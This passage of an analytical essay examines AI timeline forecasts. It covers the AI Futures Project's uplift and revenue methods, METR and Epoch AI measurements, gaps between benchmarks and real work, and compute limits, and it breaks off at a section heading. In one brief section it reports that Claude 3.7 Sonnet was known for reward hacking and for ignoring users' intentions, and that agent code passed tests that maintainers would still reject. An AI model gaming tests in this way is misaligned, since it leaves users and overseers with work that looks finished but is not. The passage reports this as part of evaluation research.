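METR thought its figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. Greenblatt's estimate covers all the labour in AI research and development, and the uplift for coding alone is presumably higher. The 4x is a geometric mean of Anthropic employees' self-reported speedups. In METR's earlier trial, developers believed AI had helped them far more than it had, so self-reports are a poor guide to the actual speedup.

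The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. The reported uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026, so uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend on the ECI. The forecasters therefore used the date when the trend would have reached that model's level, which lengthens the period to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months.

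They argue that a bias in the surveys would affect the doubling time only if it grew. This is right if employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean. A few very high answers can raise a geometric mean without moving a median. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months, longer than the surveys imply, because Lifland and Greenblatt both sensed slower growth. With 3.5 months, his date would be November 2027.

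Evidence from outside the companies' surveys comes from Epoch AI, which analysed the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public repository for Codex, its coding agent. Three language models read each accepted change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make it without AI, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each contributor's working days:

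| Quarter | Days of work observed | At least 12 unassisted hours | At least 24 unassisted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so AI probably contributed to those days. The share barely changed in the second half of 2025, then rose about eightfold in six months. This fits the forecasters' impression that coding agents became much more useful around the turn of the year.

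However, the figures can't be converted into an uplift. They describe the most productive days, and the share of days above a high threshold can grow much faster than the average. The judges often disagreed about the size of a task, and the highest of the three estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler instead of spending 24 hours on the same change.

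The forecasters have predicted uplift less accurately than most other measures. *Second Thoughts*, a commentary on *AI 2027*, points out that measured uplift was only 17% of what the scenario implied for that date, and that the overall score of 65% came more from benchmarks and data-centre construction. Part of the gap came from the starting estimate, which the forecasters have since lowered. The method that now has the most weight therefore depends on a number they have already misjudged once.

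### Revenue

The revenue method fits an exponential curve linking the ECI to the leading AI developer's annualised revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend the curve and guess what the company's revenue would be when an automated coder arrives.

The curve depends on the index rather than the date, so a slower build-up of data centres would slow projected revenue growth, and faster research would speed it up. If the automated coder corresponds to 100 times today's revenue, it is 30 index points away, or two years at 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow from Anthropic's recent 10x a year, so they use 5x to 7x. At 6x, reaching the same revenue target takes about two years and seven months, and a tenfold error in the target moves the date by more than a year.

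Revenue has the advantage that customers are paying for what AI does in practice. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers instead of research, and the curve includes neither. The forecasters thought revenue measured coding ability less directly than time horizon did. Revenue was also the one area where *AI 2027* had been too cautious. The forecasters reported that the leading developers' revenue had overtaken the scenario's by mid-2026.

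### Medians from December 2025 to August 2026

The forecasters publish the model's output and then their own forecasts, which also include considerations that the model omits. These are their own medians for the arrival of an automated coder:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
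| August 2026, 10% to 90% range | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

(The April update gives the earlier medians as late 2029 and early 2032, slightly sooner than the December post did.)

In December, Kokotajlo added a year to the model's estimate out of caution, although his intuition favoured an earlier date. He also expected the rapid growth of time horizons to slow.

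The trend did not slow in the following months, and the April update brought both medians forward by a year and a half or more. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because METR's new suite had a steeper trend, newly tested models stayed on it, and they had re-examined the older measurements. Over ten doublings, Kokotajlo's revision alone shortens the forecast by 15 months. He also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He made that change because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 when he used it, whereas the shorter doubling time rests largely on data.

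The August revisions were smaller. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizon, uplift and revenue, which made him slightly more confident. He moved the result forward by one month because of the comparison with *AI 2027*. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, which the AI Futures Project had estimated in July, and in early 2028 at 60%.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Each method has at least one input that Kokotajlo had to guess, and all three use the same projections of compute, staff and research progress, so an error in those projections would move all three dates together. The forecasters admit that they might have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing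 his uplift inputs for the full model.

Lifland again placed his own forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes. Halstead, publishing his first forecast, found the model's distribution too narrow. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. One of his concerns was that AI might become technically skilled faster than it became trustworthy, which would slow the growth of uplift. Uplift already reflects some of this problem, since engineers spend time checking unreliable work.

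The August update also corrected code that attributed the current rate of progress to humans alone, although AI was already helping a little. Because of this error, the model underestimated how fast effective compute had been growing while time horizons rose. It therefore underestimated how much compute each doubling of the time horizon needs, which made its forecasts too early.

In August the forecasters also began to assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, they had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing it down, and different authors had assumed different things. If there is any real chance of a deliberate slowdown, the new medians are earlier than they would be in a forecast of what will actually happen.

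### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the forecasters concluded that the model's forecasts had been too slow. In November, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median for this milestone was about 2030, according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

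The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. From this the forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three, the probability of a speedup that large by November was below 4%. An overall speedup of 1.7 times is also a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on experiment compute as well as employees.

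The forecasters then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
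| Keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the model's equations and inputs unchanged and discards every simulation in which AI's contribution in November 2026 differs from METR's estimate. In the surviving runs, AI has typically matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026, which is why the date is so early. When the forecasters also required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, the date moved later because the surviving runs had slower growth.

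Discarding runs is a good way to use new evidence if the model is right and only its inputs were uncertain. But the evidence was so unlikely under the August forecast that a mistake in the equations is at least as plausible an explanation, and this method cannot correct such a mistake. The forecasters looked for errors in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. If the speedup were 1.3x, the low end of its range, and the same share were due to AI, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x, which would have fit the August forecasts much more easily. But the estimate is consistent with the faster rise in Anthropic's ECI scores since October 2025. Zvi notes that this acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally. On public models alone, one could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged growth.

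The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast goes well beyond the capability data in the model. The December post calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

### Measured inputs and guesses

The AI Futures Project says openly that only some of the model's inputs come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The division runs through each of its methods:

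| Input | Basis | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of time horizons | METR's measurements, plus a choice of which years to fit | 5.5 months, later 4 to 4.5 |
| Time horizon of an automated coder | judgement | Kokotajlo: three years, later one year |
| How much easier each further doubling gets | judgement | moves Kokotajlo's December date by five years |
| ECI level and growth | Epoch AI's benchmark data | 161, rising 15 points a year |
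| Coding uplift today | a METR study, staff surveys and private estimates | 1.04x to 4x |
| Uplift of an automated coder | the model's own equations | 20x to 32x |
| Revenue per ECI point | company revenue | tenfold per 15 points |
| Revenue at the automated coder | judgement | no measurement possible yet |
| Advantage of a top researcher's taste over a median one | judgement and a small amount of data | about 4x |
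| Future compute and staff | projections from December 2025 | not updated by August 2026 |

The measured inputs to these models are mostly current growth rates, and the guessed inputs are mostly the levels that must be reached. Cotra's model had the same division, with good data on the price of compute and little on how much compute a transformative model would need. The newer guesses cover a smaller range, at least for uplift, and events can correct them within months, but the forecast date still depends on them.

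Removing the extra detail is one way to test how much it matters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its author admires the larger model's ambition but considers it "extremely sensitive to time horizon in a way I wouldn't endorse". More parameters can make a model more realistic, but they also create more opportunities for errors that are hard to notice.

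The simpler model leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, the two developments behind the AI Futures Model's fastest forecasts. It still gives 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. In most of its simulations, by 2035 AI is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient as at the start, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. Its author therefore suspects that existing trends in compute and automation would produce extremely powerful AI in the 2030s even if the faster forecasts are wrong.

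## Whether benchmark trends hold in real work

The time-horizon and ECI trends come mostly from self-contained tasks that a computer can score, but the milestones in the forecasts are jobs, such as doing all of a company's programming or research. A forecaster therefore has to assume that progress on these tasks carries over to those jobs.

The assumption that benchmark trends hold in real work can fail in two ways. AI may be worse at ordinary work than at tests but improve just as fast, in which case the trend overstates only its level of ability. It may also improve more slowly at ordinary work, so that the trend overstates its rate of improvement too.

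### How each error changes a date

An error of level adds a fixed number of doublings. If an AI's horizon on real work is a 33rd of its horizon on METR's tasks, it has log₂(33), or about five, more doublings to go. At four months per doubling, that delays the date by 20 months, whatever the target. An error of growth multiplies the whole wait, so it does more damage the further away the target is. The table shows the wait in months for an agent with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours:

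| Target horizon | No error | Level 33 times too high | Growth half as fast | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 23 | 43 | 46 | 86 |
| 1 working year | 37 | 58 | 75 | 115 |
| 10 working years | 51 | 71 | 101 | 142 |

(The 33 is one critic's estimate for OpenAI's agents. The halved growth rate is only an illustration.)

If benchmarks overstate AI's time horizon on real work by a constant factor, the error matters less when growth is superexponential, because the extra doublings needed to make up for it come late, when each takes less time. The 33-fold error delays a one-month horizon by 20 months if the doubling time is constant, but by nine months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Forecasters who expect acceleration can therefore accept a large error without changing their forecasts much.

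### Context, messiness and slow results

METR's tasks don't require knowledge of a company's code, but in a job that knowledge saves a lot of time. In the 2025 study that introduced time horizons, METR compared its contractors with people who maintained METR's own code. According to chrisg777's notes on the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long per task. By that ratio, a horizon of ten contractor hours equals between half an hour and two hours of an experienced employee's time.

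If the ratio is the same for short and long tasks, this error shifts horizons by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings but does not change how fast they grow. If knowing a project helps more on longer tasks, horizons measured in employee time will also grow more slowly than METR's.

Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. METR's own paper, quoted in Witkin's critique, lists ways in which its tasks are unrealistic. They never involve other agents, rarely require sparing use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. Lee describes ordinary workplaces where tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

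METR tested part of this objection by rating its tasks for messiness. According to chrisg777's notes, the doubling trends were similar for messier and cleaner tasks. This is some evidence that messiness lowers AI performance without slowing its improvement, but even METR's messiest tasks had answers that a program could check.

The best reason to expect slower growth is that results can be hard to check. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt. Programs can score code and mathematics automatically, but a choice of research direction is much harder to score because it may take months to prove right or wrong. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers the main question to be how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is hard to check.

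### Code that passes the tests

In August 2025, METR examined the effect of automatic scoring by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, whose maintainers had written tests for each change. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then scored 15 of the agent's submissions *holistically*, with people reading the code to judge whether a maintainer could accept it as it stood, and found that none was good enough.

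The agent often got the main function right, but according to METR's summary, its code had inadequate tests, poor formatting and general quality problems. Maintainers care about these because other people have to work with the code later, whereas a benchmark's tests usually check only whether the code runs correctly.

With only 15 submissions, the true share of acceptable ones could be as high as 18%, assuming the sample was random. Even so, tasks would have to be about six times as long to lower the success rate from 38% to 18% on a curve as shallow as the one METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5. Judging the work by a maintainer's standards could therefore cut the measured time horizon by a factor of six or more.

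The study covers a single model, so it can't show whether the gap is closing. Commenters on METR's post on the forum LessWrong asked for a repeat with newer models, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring users' intentions and for reward hacking. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that maintainers would reject many submissions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks.

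### METR's judgement tasks

For the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. On checkable work, the models had kept up with the earlier trend. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. (These are second-hand figures, and the week probably refers to 50% reliability.)

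METR also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR designs evaluations, so its staff were well placed to recognise a good proposal. Their standard was also demanding, because an organisation uses only a few of its own researchers' ideas. Newsroom America reports a human comparison only for the philosophy task. Without knowing how often people's designs would pass, it is hard to say how far behind the models were on the first task.

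A forecaster also can't extrapolate from a score of zero, because a pass-or-fail result is the same whether the models are one generation away from a useful design or ten. Finnveden's extrapolations had the same problem with arithmetic. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

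### Trials on paid work

Other groups have tested AI on work that someone needed. The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. A panel of 40 judges decides whether a reasonable client would accept the result. According to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025), the best agent in October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 0.8%. At the time, METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was between two and four hours, depending on the suite.

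Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests of digital work. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they think high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job from start to finish.

In a more recent trial, reported by Kelly Hong on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its own index, the ECI, so a high ECI ranking doesn't mean that a model can do the staff's work.

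The result is less informative about how close the models came, because a draft that needs ten minutes of editing and one that needs rewriting both fail. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a better idea of the kinds of failure. In this earlier trial, a researcher asked AI to do several of the researcher's own tasks, and colleagues gave the AI two rounds of feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed data and wrote an article that looked fine at first glance, but it had so many problems with style and factual accuracy that the researcher would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied part of an article from one website to another but messed up the footnotes.

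The researcher gave AI a 5% chance of writing a usable article by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about the start of 2029. The estimates for copying the article were 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028. So the researcher would have expected the failures Hong reported in November. Halstead's August median for an AI that could replace a lab's programmers was also January 2029, so the researcher expected a usable article to take about as long as the automation of coding.

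### Naam's argument from company data

The broadest challenge to the charts came from Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, on the day METR published its update. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calls them "badly misleading" about both current abilities and future growth. He thinks the forecasters did their best before anyone had data from real use, but should revise their forecasts now that such data exist.

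Naam's data come from two AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published how often its agents succeeded at internal research tasks of different lengths, month by month from January to July. Google followed with a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In November OpenAI extended its series and changed its method. From these figures he estimates an 80% time horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment because some failures were due to ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks or faulty tools.

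He converts ECI scores into time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, that is one doubling every four months, which matches METR's recent trend. This gives horizons of roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the company's own figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. He finds the original *AI 2027* scenario more than 100 times too high. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

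Naam accepts that exponential growth would close even a 100-fold gap in seven doublings, or a little over two years at the recent rate. His more damaging point is that growth at OpenAI was slow from June to October, which widened the gap. Google published data for only one period, so this point depends on OpenAI alone.

The AI Futures Project had already allowed for much of the gap in level between benchmarks and real work, as Naam acknowledges. Lifland's April 2025 target counted six months of a company's real work as about 10 years on METR's scale, which is a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings. Naam's factor of 33 is 5.0 doublings, so using it would add only about three months to Lifland's forecast at the recent doubling rate. It would change a forecast far more if the target included no such allowance.

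The group's newer method also depends less on this conversion because it gives the most weight to coding uplift, but slower growth in what agents can do at work would still affect it.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Both the success rates and the human times are estimates.

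OpenAI's measure differs from METR's in ways that affect the level, the growth rate or both:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed suite, the same for every model | Research work at the company, which changes from month to month |
| Human time | Contractors new to the task, or an estimate | Estimated hours of human work |
| Success | A program's score, with reviews for cheating | The agent finishes without a person's help |
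| Conditions | Clear, self-contained instructions | The company's own code, tools and instructions |

If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, differences in how long people take could explain much of Naam's 33-fold gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. Dividing 33 by those numbers leaves a factor of about 2 to 7 for other differences, including unclear instructions and a stricter standard of success. METR's comparison of tests with human review suggests that the stricter standard could account for a factor of that size.

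The two levels therefore can't be compared directly. Given the 33-fold difference, a forecaster shouldn't read METR's horizon as the length of task that an employee at an AI company can safely hand over to a model, though METR's measurements could still be correct.

Agents with a 16-minute horizon can still be useful. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Someone who can quickly spot a bad result may gladly give an agent a three-hour task that it has a 46% chance of completing successfully. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes harder cases, where work that looks finished contains mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

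The growth rate in OpenAI's figures depends partly on which tasks its researchers give agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also learn which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate it. Their habits were changing quickly, as the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October at OpenAI's list prices.

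The average success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers gave agents more monitoring and less programming, the average would rise even if the agents had not improved.

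### Is real work also improving more slowly?

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, so the success rates for two lengths of task are enough to draw one for each month. Placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
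|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% reliability, agents improved a little more slowly at OpenAI than on METR's tasks. At 80%, they hardly improved, which agrees with Naam. The 16 minutes match his figure partly by coincidence, because he got his by adjusting a lower one. The two rows differ because the agents' odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve.

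The 80% row extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, and a small change in the data would change it a lot. If agents had completed 31% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. Naam had more detailed figures, including results for short tasks, but they cover only the four months from June to October, enough time for about one doubling on METR's recent trend. Given the slope of the October curve, one doubling raises success on a fixed task from 72% to 80%, so an error of a few percentage points could hide most of the increase.

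The 80% horizon could also grow slowly in real work even while agents became much more capable. Suppose that 15% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a broken tool or an impossible request. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent then has to succeed at 94% of the rest. On the October curve, this divides the 80% horizon by eight but the 50% horizon by only 1.7. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, though its size is uncertain. Better tools and clearer requests could reduce these failures without any improvement in the models, but until then they will hold back anyone who needs reliable agents.

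Most of the other evidence doesn't show growth, because Hong's trial, the Remote Labor Index figures and METR's review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe a single point in time. They suggest that benchmarks greatly overstate how capable AI is at real work. METR's finding that messier tasks follow a similar trend suggests that growth on those tasks is not much slower than on benchmarks, but only for work that a program can score.

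The latest evidence for faster growth, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, has the same limitation. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* limits the finding to tasks that are easy to measure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate from Anthropic's internal index as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also thought the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

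There is strong evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI performs at work, but much weaker evidence that they overstate how fast it is improving. Forecasters can correct for the overstated performance by setting a longer target, as Lifland did. They have no comparable correction for the rate of improvement, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the forecast date.

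Slower growth is most likely on tasks that call for judgement, such as choosing experiments. Even if coding horizons keep doubling every four months, slow improvement in judgement would delay a superhuman AI researcher more than an automated coder.

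## What compute still contributes to forecasts

AI progress depends partly on compute, which developers have multiplied every year since 2019 but can't keep multiplying indefinitely. With a model linking compute to capability, a forecaster can calculate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress, whereas a forecaster who extends a trend over calendar time has to guess a new slope. Most of the newer forecasts no longer use compute to define the endpoint, but it still affects how quickly developers get there.

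In the 2025 study that introduced time horizons, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with extra investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. Its example of a naive extrapolation starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and reaches one month after about eight doublings of 218 days each, or 4.8 years. If each doubling took 50% longer, reaching one month would take 7.2 years.

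### How much a slowdown would delay the forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated such a delay. In their model, an agent's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers spend compute on experiments. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress soon settles at a rate proportional to that growth, so the growth of physical compute determines both parts of effective compute. Because OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, the model implies that

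**future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)**

with all growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

The two steady trends alone don't establish the causal claim, which comes from the model's assumptions. The most contestable of these is that compute alone limits research on algorithms. That assumption rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

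One part of the forecasting model was tested on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and the compute varies, so differences in time horizon should come from compute. Most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and METR measured the Llama ones less carefully than usual. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Its slope was about 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. Doubling the horizon through compute alone would take about 4.6 times as much.

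The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's forecast of its spending to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025, and assumes that chips will keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% reliability | 2 years |
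| One-month horizon at 50% reliability | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The delay is longer for harder milestones because agents have more doublings left when compute growth slows. Going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon takes about two doublings, or 14 months at the old rate. In the projection this step takes about two years longer, so each doubling after the slowdown takes roughly an extra year. On the curve METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon. About three extra doublings would account for the difference between a four-year delay and a seven-year one.

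Two checks change the result by very different amounts. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as an input to algorithmic progress, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The second check allowed for diminishing returns, because the largest models in the two families fell slightly below the line. With a curve that flattens as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The data are too limited to show which version is right, since they cover only two families, both well below the frontier.

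The study is better evidence about how sensitive the trend is to compute than about particular dates, because it relies on one company's spending plans from 2025 and a seven-month doubling time, and horizons have grown faster since then.

### Power, chips and money to 2030

The compute used in the largest training runs is still growing 4x to 5x a year, but several limits could slow that growth around the end of the decade.

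Electricity is probably the tightest constraint on the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the power available by 2030 would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and that chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹, with wide ranges around both figures. The smaller of these is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest run would reach that size at the end of 2029 if it grew 4x a year, and at the end of 2028 if it grew 5x.

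Chip supply also limits how fast training runs can grow. The total computing power of chips sold grows only about 2.5x a year, so if the largest run grows 4x a year, its share of new chips must grow 1.6x a year. If the largest run used 3% of the year's new chips in 2026, the 2030 run would use about 20%. Other companies would also want those chips, and the developer would need chips to serve its own customers.

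Money would run short a little later. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4x a year, its cost grows 2.5x to 3x a year, even as compute gets cheaper. A run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would, at 2.5x a year, grow to about $40 billion in 2030 and pass $240 billion in 2032. Cotra's ceiling for a single run, 1% of the largest economy's output, would be about $300 billion by then. Spending in her model doesn't reach that ceiling until the early 2040s, so faster growth would use up the available money about ten years sooner.

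Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, physical compute grows about 1.4x to 1.65x a year, mostly because chips get cheaper. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, if compute growth fell from 4x a year to that range, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to between 19 and 29 months. Extrapolating the trend by calendar date would miss this slowdown. Compute growth could also slow earlier and more gradually. Whitfill and colleagues cite two Epoch AI researchers who argue that lengthening lead times will slow it.

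These limits matter most to forecasts with distant targets. If agents need only three or four more doublings, at four months each, they will reach the target well before 2029. If they need fifteen, the forecast covers most of the years of slower growth. Aschenbrenner's advice to spread probability over OOMs instead of years follows the same reasoning.

### Why training compute explains less than it did

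Forecasters could once learn a lot about a model from the size of its training run. They can learn less from it now, as shown by GPT-5's smaller training run and the gains that reasoning training produced with little compute.

Reinforcement learning made such gains possible partly because it started from a small base. A developer that spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling its total training compute. Someone who tracked only the total would see it double and be surprised by the improvement. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total does, unless the developer cuts pre-training. A trend fitted to the catch-up period would therefore be too steep for later years.

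Compute used after training also matters more. Models such as o1 and o3 think for longer before they answer, and companies run many agents at once. At the rate the median OpenAI researcher used agents in October 2026, a 250-day working year would cost about $600,000 at list prices. None of this use counts toward a model's training compute, but it affects how fast the company can develop the next model. Zvi Mowshowitz's post on METR's Anthropic study quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

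Experiments also take up a large share of compute. In their diminishing-returns check, Whitfill and colleagues follow an Epoch AI estimate and assume that training uses only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. A developer in that position could make its largest run several times bigger without buying more chips by running fewer experiments, or shrink it to run more of them. The size of the largest run then depends partly on how the developer divides its compute, and it tracks the company's total less closely than it did when forecasters began collecting the data.

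The AI Futures Project has similar doubts about letting one number for training compute stand for capability, though its model still does so.

### Effective compute needs a measure of capability

Forecasters can count FLOP without knowing what a model can do, but estimating effective compute also requires measuring algorithmic gains at a fixed level of performance. The estimated gain depends on the test, ranging from about 1.7x a year for image recognition to 6x for a combination of 38 benchmarks.

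Whitfill and colleagues use the link between time horizons and compute to estimate algorithmic progress. If horizons double every seven months, they grow by 0.52 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Each OOM of effective compute adds 0.454 OOM to the horizon, so effective compute must have grown by 1.14 OOM a year. If physical compute grew 4x a year, or 0.60 OOM, algorithmic progress accounts for the other 0.54 OOM, or about 3.4x a year. Their estimate, from slightly different data, is 3.5x.

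They point out that this is close to the estimate Ho and colleagues made from text prediction, but this is a weak check because the 95% interval on that estimate runs from about 1.9x to 37x. If the doubling time is instead four months, as it has been recently, and the assumptions about chips and training runs stay the same, horizons grow by 0.90 OOM a year, effective compute by 1.99, and algorithms by 1.39, or about 24x a year.

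A compute forecast can be circular. If a forecaster derives the growth of effective compute from time horizons and then uses effective compute to predict time horizons, the two conversions cancel, and the forecast only extends the trend in time horizons over calendar time. The model adds information only when one of its inputs departs from its past growth. It can then estimate how much the trend would change, provided the forecaster has correctly divided past progress between physical compute and algorithms. This division is the hardest part to measure, and an error in it doesn't show while all the inputs grow at their usual rates.

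### METR's study of Anthropic

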